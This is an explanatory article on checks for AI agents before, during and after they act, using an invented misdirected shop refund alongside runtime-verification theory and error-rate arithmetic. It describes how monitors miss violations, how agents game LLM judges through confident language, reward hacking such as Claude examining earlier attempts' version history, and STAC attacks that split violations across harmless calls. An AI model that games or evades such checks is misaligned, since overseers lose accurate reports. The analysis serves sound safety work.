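# Checks on AI agents before, during and after they act, and how those checks fail

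## What is checked before, during and after an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can run commands, edit files, change database records or send requests over the web, often for dozens of steps without human involvement. Companies now use agents for programming, customer service and research. Because agents' actions change things outside the conversation, developers add checks. A check is any procedure that returns a verdict on an action, a record of actions or a result, whether a program, a model or a person carries it out. Some checks run before an action and can stop it, others run while the agent works, and others inspect the results afterwards. All of them have to rely on what is visible at the time, although the real result of an action often becomes clear only later.

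### The agent loop

The model acts on files and databases only by writing tool calls, each of which names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. *How the agent loop works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a message reporting the fix. Because this message contains no tool call, the harness ends the loop, and it would do so whether or not the task had succeeded.

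Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish four parts of a world-acting system: the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The environment holds the state that actions can change, such as files, balances and order records. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference between trace and state with a flight booking. The trace may end with a message confirming the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so even a complete trace does not show whether each step was warranted.

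### An invented refund

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop orders a desk lamp for $80, the page hangs, and she presses the button again. The shop now has two orders, 4101 and 4102, placed eleven seconds apart and both on her own card. A week later she buys the same lamp for her office on her employer's card (order 4139). Then she writes to the shop's support agent that she paid twice for the lamp and wants a refund for the duplicate.

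The agent confirms her identity and searches her orders for the lamp. The search tool returns the two most recent matches, 4102 and 4139, and doesn't indicate that there is a third. The agent assumes the later order, 4139, is the duplicate, refunds it and closes the ticket with a message confirming the refund. The $80 goes to the employer's card. Five weeks later the customer checks her own card statement, finds both charges still there and disputes one with her bank.

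The delay is realistic, because card networks typically let cardholders open a dispute up to 120 days after the payment, according to *How disputes work*, a help page from the payment processor Stripe. The network then takes the disputed amount from the shop's balance and holds it until the case ends. Stripe lets shops cancel an eligible card refund in its dashboard for only 30 minutes, according to its page *Refund and cancel payments*. On those terms, the shop might not have heard of the mistake until four months later, long after it could have reversed it.

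Part of the delay was avoidable, because the shop's database showed from the start that 4101 and 4102 were charged to the same card eleven seconds apart. Only the customer could supply the rest of the information, and she had no reason to look before her statement came.

### Four checks on the same action

Suppose the shop had four checks. The table lists them with the bank dispute, which also works as a check, though the shop did not design it as one.

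| Check | What it reads | When the verdict comes | Who receives it | What the shop can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition test | The proposed call and the current order records | Just before the refund | The agent, as an error message | Everything; no money has moved |
| Permission gate | The proposed call and the shop's rules | Just before the refund, or later if a person has to answer | The agent, and any employee who approves refunds | Everything; no money has moved |
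| Runtime monitor | The trace so far | After each step | The harness, which can halt the agent, or an operator | Steps still to come, and the refund for half an hour |
| Postcondition evaluator | The records left behind, sometimes the trace as well | After the agent finishes | Developers, or a training process | In a test copy of the shop, everything; in the live shop, the refund if the verdict comes within half an hour |
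| Bank dispute | The cardholder's complaint | Five weeks later | The shop's finance staff | The refund is past cancelling; the shop has to ask for the money back |

A precondition is something that must hold before an action makes sense. The term comes from program verification, where a program meets its specification if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition. *StateMirror* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. It collects the preconditions of a proposed action that are false in the current environment, and classes the call as hallucinated if there are any. For example, a call to edit a file that does not exist would be classed as hallucinated.

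For the refund, the shop's test might require that the order exists, that the customer paid for it, that nobody has refunded it before and that the amount does not exceed the price. Order 4139 meets all four conditions, so the set of violations is empty and the call goes ahead. A fifth condition would have stopped it by requiring any order refunded as a duplicate to have a matching order on the same card within a few minutes. Order 4139 has no such match, unlike order 4102. The agent would have received an error and could have searched again with little extra work.

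A permission gate compares the call with rules on what the agent may do, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. In Anthropic's agent software, developers list tools that run without approval and tools that never run, and choose a mode that governs the rest. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the shop's rule allows refunds of up to $100, the $80 refund passes. A stricter rule would have sent the request to an employee, but an employee who saw only an order number, an amount and the word "duplicate" would have had little reason to object.

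A runtime monitor follows the trace while the agent works. It can enforce rules that inspecting a single call cannot, such as "verify identity before any refund" or "no more than three refunds in one conversation". Attackers exploit the lack of such rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites success rates above 90% for STAC, a set of attacks that spread a violation over a chain of individually harmless tool calls. In the refund case, the trace shows an identity check, a search, a refund and a message in the right order, so the monitor raises no alarm. There are also rules that no monitor can settle from a finite record. An alarm just after the refund would still have given the shop time to cancel. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, which documents how developers attach their own checks to its coding agent, a check that runs after a tool call can send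 such a warning to the model "even though the tool already ran".

The postcondition evaluator inspects the final state. Anthropic's illustrative evaluator for a support agent handling a refund expects a ticket with the status "resolved" and a refund with the status "processed". It also requires calls that verify identity, refund at most $100 and send a confirmation, and it has a language model assess whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The agent in the invented case could pass every check, because the expected state doesn't specify which order to refund. This is easy to fix in a test, because whoever wrote the test invented the customer and knows that the right order is 4102. Postcondition evaluators are less exact in the live shop, where real money is at stake, because nobody has written down the right answer in advance. Anthropic's guide lists this lack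 of ground truth for grading among the weaknesses of production monitoring.

### One term for different moments

Surveys also sort checks by when they happen, but they define the stages differently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses "pre-execution verification" only for a check of the whole plan before the agent carries out any of it. Its "runtime verification" checks each action just before it runs, or checks the next few steps, and its "post-hoc verification" analyzes the complete trace. By that usage the shop's permission gate is runtime verification, but Wang and colleagues count a check that blocks an unauthorized action as pre-execution. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats monitoring a trace against a temporal specification (a rule about the order of events) as the defining task of runtime verification.

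Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues classify, 15 check before execution as they define it, 8 at runtime and 6 afterwards, while 9 have no defined moment. If the boundary were drawn at the single action instead, many of the 8 would count as checks beforehand. The survey also separates systems that only report a violation from systems that intervene, although the underlying papers commonly call both "runtime monitoring". Readers can't properly assess a claim that runtime verification prevented some harm without knowing whether the verdict came before the call ran and whether anything acted on it.

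### A verdict that arrives late

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, put the delay into a formula. If the agent acts at time t and the verdict arrives after a delay Δ, then

v(t+Δ) = V(τ(t, t+Δ), η)

v is the verdict, V is the checker, τ(t, t+Δ) is the segment of the executed trace between the action and the verdict, and η is the checker's specification, including any tolerances. In the refund case, Δ is about a minute for the postcondition evaluator, and η requires a refund with the status "processed". For the bank dispute, Δ is five weeks, τ extends to the customer's complaint, and η counts an uncontested charge as good. The same action passes the first check and later fails the second, and each verdict is correct under its own specification.

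Under the formula, a shop can improve a verdict by waiting for a longer τ, in which case it loses the chance to undo the action, or by writing a better η. For the lamp, a better η would have been enough. In Armesto and Kolb's model, the verdict also enters the agent's memory, so a late failure can change what the agent does next time.

The notation fits some checks better than others. Armesto and Kolb list precondition tests and permission gates among the checks it covers, but these have no executed segment to read, only a proposal and the trace that led up to it. An evaluator that queries a database reads state, which enters the formula only if the query's result counts as part of the trace. The model also requires the final verdict to be a pass with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. This condition applies to the verdict, so an agent could meet it while refunding the wrong orders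 if V fails to detect the error.

Armesto and Kolb write that "None is an oracle" among precondition tests, permissions, runtime monitors, provenance constraints (rules about where data came from) and postcondition evaluators, and that all of them can be incomplete, noisy or gameable. They add that without some such check, neither the agent nor its overseers could make sense of an action whose result is still outstanding. Their perspective paper contains no new experiments and draws its hypotheses from squirrels, which bury nuts and find out much later whether the store survived. The figures it reports come from their companion benchmark and concern memory in software projects. Their premise that no check is an oracle is sensible, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

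### Errors and defects

A check can raise a false alarm, by flagging, blocking or failing something acceptable, or it can produce a miss, by passing something it should have caught. All four checks on the lamp refund produced misses. Anthropic describes a false alarm in which a benchmark's grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. In another test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen, and the grader failed the model. How much either kind of error matters depends on how rare wrong actions are.

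A silent failure is an action that has a wrong effect without anything signaling it. The lamp refund was a silent failure for five weeks. Several papers use narrower definitions, which differ in where the silence begins. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers tool responses that look successful but do not answer the request. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) requires a call that appears to succeed, information that is insufficient for the task, and no adequate disclosure of the gap. The shop's search tool meets that definition because it returned two of three orders without indicating that one was missing, so the refund went wrong a step before any money moved. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies failures at the end of the task, where the agent reports that it has completed the task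 but the database shows otherwise, and calls them false success.

An agent can serve as a check on its own tools, but it is much less reliable when a tool fails silently. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials with six models in which the experimenters planted faults in the tools. The agents treated the fault as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none. Subtracting that false-alarm rate leaves 64.5 percentage points for announced errors and 32.0, about half as much, for silent ones.

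Armesto and Kolb's three adjectives describe separate defects that need different repairs. An incomplete check never examines the thing that went wrong. The refund evaluator without an order number is incomplete, and running it more carefully would not help. A check that fails to run is also incomplete. In Anthropic's coding agent, if a developer's check before a tool call exceeds its time limit, the call by default continues through the normal permission rules. If the check's file path is mistyped, the check never starts. Developers can change the setting so that such a failure blocks the call.

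A noisy check examines the right thing but reaches the wrong result. For example, an employee might compare the three lamp orders and confuse two of them. The errors aren't always random, since the grader that rejected 96.12 would have rejected it every time. Better rules, comparison with human judgment, or a second opinion whose errors have different causes can help.

A check is gameable when the agent can influence what makes it err. Advani studied LLM judges, which are language models that read a trace or an output and return pass or fail. Traces that contained confident language about completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on "completed", regardless of what had happened. This is only a systematic error as long as nothing in the agent's training or instructions depends on the judge. Once the judge's verdict feeds back into the agent's behaviour, the agent can exploit the error, because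 it writes the language that raises the score.

An agent games a check when it passes without achieving the result the check is meant to confirm. This is usually called reward hacking when the verdict serves as a training reward or a score, and it doesn't require an intention to deceive. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier attempts. The agent in the lamp case made a mistake that the checks missed, but it didn't game them. If the shop trained its next agent on the same evaluator, however, every refund with the status "processed" would earn the reward, and the agent could earn it most quickly by refunding whichever order the search returned first.

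## What a monitor can and cannot decide from a record of actions

A runtime monitor judges an agent from the actions it has taken so far, and for some rules that is never enough. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies such monitors, established which rules these are long before language models existed. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) contrasts runtime verification with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and so needs a precise description of it. A monitor examines only the execution in progress and can work without such a description. This suits a language model, whose possible behaviour nobody can write down in full.

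### Safety and liveness

The theory treats a rule as a set of traces. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set. The shop's rule "no refund before the agent has verified the customer's identity" is the set of all traces in which every refund comes after a verification.

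A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that already rules P out:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. The refund rule fits this description because an agent that refunds an unverified customer has permanently broken the rule, even if it checks her identity a minute later.

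A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. "The agent eventually confirms every refund to the customer" is a liveness property because, however long the customer has waited, the next message could still be the confirmation.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The agent refunds the duplicate order and no other" splits into never refunding a wrong order (safety) and eventually refunding the duplicate, order 4102 (liveness). An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property, so a monitor that checks only safety can't distinguish it from an agent that carefully refunds only the right order.

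### A monitor for the refund rule

A monitor that could only return true or false would often have to give a verdict too early, so Bauer and colleagues use three verdicts. The verdict on a finite trace is true if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise.

Their worked example concerns a C++ program that must not start a thread before it has finished initializing. The refund rule has the same form, "not refund until verify". To build its monitor, the shop first classifies each tool call as a successful identity check (verify), a refund, or anything else. The monitor starts in a waiting state, where the verdict is not yet known. A successful check moves it to a state where the verdict is true, and a refund moves it to a state where the verdict is false. It never leaves either state, because no later event can change the verdict.

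| Current state | Verdict | After verify | After refund | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Not yet known | Verified | Broken | Waiting |
| Verified | True | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Broken | False | Broken | Broken | Broken |

In the lamp conversation, the identity check came first, so the monitor reached "true" at the first step. Later actions could not change that verdict, even if they included thirty wrong refunds. To use the same machine as a gate, the harness gives it each proposed call before running it and refuses any call that would lead to "Broken".

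The monitor stores only its current state, however long the conversation is. Bauer and colleagues give a general way to build monitors for rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their method builds one automaton for the rule and one for its negation, then removes from each the states from which it can no longer accept. The verdict is false if the trace leaves the rule's automaton with no remaining state, and true if it leaves the negation's automaton with none. The monitor's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, but almost all the monitors they built for a collection of practical specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

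Strictly, "not refund until verify" also requires a verification to happen at some point. A weaker rule that only forbids refunds before verification has the same monitor. The two rules differ only on an endless conversation with neither a refund nor a verification, which no monitor can observe in full.

### Rules that never get a verdict

A monitor cannot decide the rule "the agent eventually confirms every refund" from an unfinished trace. If the trace ends just after a refund, the agent may still confirm it and make no more refunds, which would satisfy the rule, or it may never confirm it, which would violate the rule. If the trace ends after the confirmation, the agent may still make another refund and never confirm that one. The same reasoning applies to every unfinished trace, so the monitor for this rule has only one state, and its verdict is always "not yet known".

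Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict of true or false. They call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces, following a definition by Pnueli and Zaks. For the confirmation rule, even the empty trace is ugly. Such rules are common. Of 97 usable formulas in the collection of practical specifications, 43 produced a monitor that could never give a verdict (a later passage in the same paper gives the number as 44).

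Under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, a rule is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible, even if one never comes. This includes some rules that are neither safety properties, which a finite trace can prove violated, nor co-safety properties, which a finite trace can prove satisfied. Other definitions are narrower. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* discusses a property that is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under Schneider's, which covers only safety properties. A claim that a tool handles "all monitorable rules" therefore depends on which definition is used.

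An earlier paper by the same three authors, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), splits the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". The confirmation rule is possibly false while a refund awaits its confirmation and possibly true the rest of the time, so an operator can see which obligations are open. Once the harness ends the agent's loop, the shop can count "possibly false" as a failure, much as Dantas and colleagues judge an agent's plan as a finite sequence. But this is wrong if the confirmation wasn't due within the run, for example because the shop's mail system sends it an hour later.

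The other way is to add a deadline, for example "the agent confirms every refund within five further tool calls". The monitor then needs a countdown for each open refund. The countdown starts at five, drops by one with each call that doesn't confirm the refund, and is cleared when the refund is confirmed. If it reaches zero, the verdict is false. The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, which a finite trace can refute. No finite trace can prove it true, because the next refund might go unconfirmed. The deadline also makes the rule stricter than what the shop wanted, so a refund confirmed on the sixth call now causes a false alarm.

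### Stopping a run and editing it

A monitor that detects a violation may still be unable to prevent it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and stop the system before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism must judge each execution on its own, without comparing it with other possible executions. It can't let an execution that currently violates the rule continue in the hope of a later repair, because the execution might end before the repair happens. It must also reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that, under these three conditions, a mechanism can enforce only safety properties.

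Stopping an agent therefore can't guarantee that a refund is followed by its confirmation. In Schneider's example, the mechanism prevents a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still take the money and do nothing.

A monitor also cannot enforce rules about information flow, because it must judge each execution on its own. Whether an agent's message reveals something about a customer's address can depend on what the agent would have written if the address had been different, and the trace contains only what it did write. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading an address", but it will then block harmless messages too.

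A monitor can't enforce some safety properties by halting the system either. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can detect a violation, but halting the system won't prevent it, since "the passage of time cannot be stopped". Halting does work if the limit is a number of execution steps. The shop could enforce its five-call deadline by stopping the agent after the fourth call without a confirmation, but then the customer would never get her confirmation.

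Monitors that can suppress actions and insert their own can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. The shop's harness could hold back each refund until the agent has also written the confirmation, then release both, so that outside the harness either both happen or neither does. Or it could send a standard confirmation whenever the agent fails to. Both approaches have drawbacks for an agent that decides each step from the result of the last one. A held refund has no result yet, so the harness has to return a placeholder, which the agent may misread. A standard confirmation would have wrongly told the lamp customer, as the agent did, that she had her money back.

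When a monitor refuses an action, agent software usually returns an error and lets the agent continue. Schneider also considered this response and found that a monitor that can either do this or stop the agent can enforce no more rules than one that can only stop it.

### Rule languages for agents

AgentSpec, a language for writing rules about agents, divides each rule into a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. For the shop, the trigger would be a proposed refund, the predicate would be "the agent has not verified this customer", and the enforcement would be to refuse the call. In terms of the state machine, the trigger picks out the event, the predicate tests the current state, and the enforcement replaces the move to "Broken". Something other than this rule has to record the verification when it happens.

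*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* places AgentSpec among the languages whose rules typically inspect the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. It adds that some of these engines keep state, and that developers can encode a finite history with enough custom code. One flag is enough for the refund rule. The confirmation deadline is harder to check because the violation is something that didn't happen. The shop would have to run the rule on every call and keep a countdown. If the deadline were in minutes, it would need a timer that fires even when the agent makes no calls.

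The same paper uses a temporal logic that can refer to data and time limits. One of its rules reads:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Under this rule, every destructive action a must come at some point after an approval for a. The difficulty is deciding what a stands for. In the paper's generic version, a is the whole chain of calls. One recorded chain contains a search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The software reduces this chain to an approval followed by a destructive action, so it raises no alarm. Because this version drops the arguments of the calls, a confirmation about one record would also have allowed the agent to delete another. The paper's more specific rules keep the values they need, such as the payee of a transfer.

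### What the record leaves out

All these results assume that the monitor receives every relevant event, that its information is current and that somebody wrote down the right rule.

For an agent with broad tools, the hardest thing to guarantee is that the monitor receives every relevant event, correctly classified. Schneider observes that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run shell commands might issue a refund through the payment processor's command-line program, and a monitor that watches only for calls to the shop's refund tool would miss it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* identified approvals by keywords and misclassified some events at first. The list had to be corrected because "ack"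 matched unrelated Slack tools and some read-only lookups counted as approvals. Missing events can also cause false alarms. The recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, contain no approvals, so a rule requiring approval before a payment fires on every payment. The runs also lack timestamps, so a monitor cannot check any deadline in minutes.

Even a complete record can be out of date by the time the action runs. The shop's check might find that nobody has refunded order 4102, and an employee might then refund it by hand a second before the agent's call goes through. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The shop can avoid it by having the database check that the order hasn't been refunded and record the refund in one indivisible operation. Agents that work through a screen rarely have that option. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer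 Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns recurring desktop tasks into scripts and has a vision-language model approve each step that changes something. The model decides from the most recent stored screenshot, so a dialog box that opens afterwards can still intercept the click.

The lamp refund went wrong for the remaining reason, which is that no rule required the refunded order to be the duplicate. Automatically translating people's wishes into formal rules is not yet a reliable fix. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. That is one benchmark, and it covers planning problems rather than shop rules. Still, a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning is dangerous because the monitor will enforce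 it without any sign of trouble.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

A rule of the form "if A happens, then B must hold" is true of every trace in which A never happens, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. One of the generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* requires approval before an agent removes a protection, for example by unlocking or disabling something. The rule never raised an alarm on AgentDojo because the benchmark's tasks include no tools for removing protections, so the lack of alarms isn't evidence that the agents would have asked for approval. The same thing can happen if a shop renames its refund tool and forgets to update the rule's trigger.

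Three-valued verdicts expose only some of these cases. Under the identity rule, a conversation with no verification and no refund ends as "not yet known" rather than "true", which shows that nothing in it determined whether the rule was satisfied. But the rule "every refund for a duplicate has a matching order on the same card" can never become true on an unfinished trace, so it ends as "not yet known" after fifty correct refunds and also after none. The monitor has to count how often the rule was triggered to distinguish the two. Developers can also give the monitor a trace designed to break the rule and check whether it raises the alarm.

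Where the condition appears in a rule also matters. If the rule is "if the order database is always reachable, every refund matches an order", a single outage makes the condition false for the whole trace, and from then on the rule permits any refund. The shop should apply the condition to each refund separately.

### Checking the next action instead of the last one

Checking the result of an action takes time and money, and Suh and colleagues argue that checks before each action make this largely unnecessary. Suppose an action returns successfully but fails to have its intended effect. The script's next action was planned for the state that effect should have produced, so its precondition will be false and the check before it will catch the error. This check comes one step late, but it uses a screenshot the system needs anyway, and the system responds by not taking the next step.

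The argument works well for tightly linked steps on a screen. In one example, a cookie banner blocks a click meant for an email field. If the next step is to type the address, a check that the field is active will fail before the agent types anything.

Checking the next action's precondition is sure to catch a missing effect only if the precondition implies that effect. Otherwise, the effect can be missing while the next action still looks fine. In the lamp case, the intended effect is a refund of order 4102. The next action is the confirmation message. Its precondition would naturally be that a refund has gone through, and the refund of 4139 satisfies that. A precondition that named the order would not have helped if the agent had written it, because the agent believed 4139 was the duplicate and would have named that order. Other effects matter only much later, such as a number in the wrong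 spreadsheet cell that no step reads until the end of the month.

The last action has no successor, so Suh and colleagues reserve a separate check of the outcome for it, along with a judge that inspects the finished task. They also exempt writes that leave nothing on the screen, such as an email sent through a mail service's API, and say these need another safeguard. In six of the 16 failed runs that a human annotator confirmed, the failure happened inside a script and never appeared on the screen. Their step-by-step judge, which works from screenshots, located none of the six. The sample had also left out the most common failure, a missing software library, which shows up only in a script's output.

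Noticing an error one step late is harmless only if the shop can still reverse the action. It could cancel a wrong refund within the processor's half hour, but it couldn't recall an email containing another customer's address. Suh and colleagues assume that separate guardrails protect irreversible actions such as a click on "Pay now", so their argument doesn't remove the need for those guardrails.

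It also assumes that somebody wrote the precondition with the previous step's effect in mind. In their system, the verifying model infers the precondition from the task, the code, the screen and a comment explaining the step. That comment was missing from 99.9% of the steps subject to the check in scripts built with one of their two base models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The verifier would have received only a restatement of the command, such as "press ctrl+q", which doesn't indicate what should already have happened. The researchers had another language model add the missing explanations before they tested the verifier.

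## The arithmetic of imperfect checks

Most checks on agents raise some false alarms and miss some bad actions, although a monitor that applies an exact rule to a complete record makes no errors of its own. The harm from false alarms and misses depends on how rare bad actions are, how many checks there are, whether the agent can try again, and whether training rewards it for passing.

### Rare bad actions

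Suppose that one action in 1,000 is bad, and that a check flags 90% of bad actions and 1% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are bad and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable actions. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. If r is the share of bad actions, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

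Many people would guess something close to 90%, because they overlook how rare bad actions are. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy.

Catching every bad action would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same calculation for software that detects intruders on computer systems. Axelsson assumed a site with a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software detected all 20, two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at one in 1,000. These inputs were guesses, but the result depends little on the detection rate: at the lower false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the software detected only 70% of the intruders'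 entries.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If each harmless step independently has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless session of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). In practice false alarms may cluster, for example because one project keeps using an unusual command. The average is still two alarms per session, but they occur in fewer sessions.

An error rate therefore means little unless it is clear whether it applies to single actions or whole sessions. If bad actions occur independently, 18% of 200-step sessions contain at least one. If a check judged whole sessions with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

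*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. The false alarm rates of 13 independent tools ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones. If 2% of references are invented, which the paper describes as realistic for a conference, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, the highest share among these tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the invented references but wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones, so only about 10% of its flags would be right. Because a person has to review every flag, Kim and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate largely determines whether a conference can use a tool.

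Whether 8% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. There are about eleven false alarms for each right one, so acting on every alarm is worthwhile if a bad action does more than eleven times as much harm as a needless interruption. An error message that makes the shop's agent search its orders again does almost no harm. Calling an employee is more disruptive, and after enough false alarms the employee may stop looking closely. Axelsson expected security staff to react this way, based on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, though he knew of no experiments on intrusion alarms.

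### Adding a second check

If two checks each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing and 10% still get through. The share can also fall below 1% if each check is especially good at catching what the other misses.

All four of the shop's checks missed the lamp refund because none of them looked for a matching order. A fifth check that also didn't look for one would have missed it too.

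Even a partial overlap in what checks miss limits the benefit of adding more. Suppose no available check can detect 5% of bad actions, and each check misses another 5% at random. Two checks together then miss about 5.3%, and three miss 5.01%. If their errors were fully independent, three checks that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. The shop would gain more from one check that reads different information, such as the card number on each order, than from several more that read the same trace.

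Extra checks also add false alarms, unless the shop requires them to agree. The table shows the options for two checks with independent errors, each with the rates used above.

| When the shop acts | Bad actions missed | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Either check raises an alarm | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 19% | 0.01% | 89% |

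If the two checks always made the same errors, all three rows would be identical to the first.

LLM judges share many of their errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. On average, a judge accepted about half of these answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, six or more judges would have accepted the same wrong answer in about 15% of cases, but this happened in a third of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

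Asking more judges and taking the majority verdict can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar proves that, in the limit of many attempts, this happens exactly when voting raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. The judges were the same in both cases, so the value of voting has to be measured on the tasks at hand.

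Results also depend on how a developer combines the checks. When Kim and colleagues let a model look up references in databases, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, which is the "either" row of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate rose about 3.4-fold. A cascade worked better: a rule-based program decided the clear cases and passed only uncertain ones to a model. With GPT-5.1 as the model, the cascade caught 97% of invented references with 3.9% false alarms. When the same model could call the program freely, it caught 98% with 47% false alarms. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's figures as an upper bound on its performance because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

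Another approach is to give the checks different jobs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses one component to propose specific errors in a mathematical solution and a second to decide whether each proposed error is real and serious. The researchers compared this with repeated voting by the same model on competition problems, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Voting rejected 38% of invalid solutions, and that rate levelled off as they added votes. The two-part method rejected 70%, and 90% after they trained the second component.

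### Retrying until a check passes

Developers often let an agent try again after a failed check. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that a right attempt passes, and b the chance that a wrong one passes. (Papers on retrying call a wrong attempt that passes a "false positive", a term that papers on alarms use for a false alarm.) An attempt is right and passes with probability pa, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)b. The agent stops at the first pass, so

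share of passing results that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.2, a = 0.95 and b = 0.1, this is 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that something passes without making a passing result more trustworthy.

| Attempts allowed | A right result passes | A wrong result passes | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
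| 1 | 19.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 70.2% | 29.6% | 0.2% |

The check is still useful, since only 20% of attempts would be right without it. But the first attempt produces a wrong result 8% of the time and usually fails openly otherwise. After 20 attempts, nearly all the open failures have become passes, and three in ten of those passes are wrong. Nie and colleagues use the reciprocal of the formula's result to measure the work left for a human reviewer, who here must review 1.42 passing results for every right one.

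Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this ceiling holds however much computing power a developer uses. A weak model with unlimited retries therefore can't match a strong one if the strong model's single attempts are right more often than the weak model's passing results. The researchers confirmed this for several models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using its original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct.

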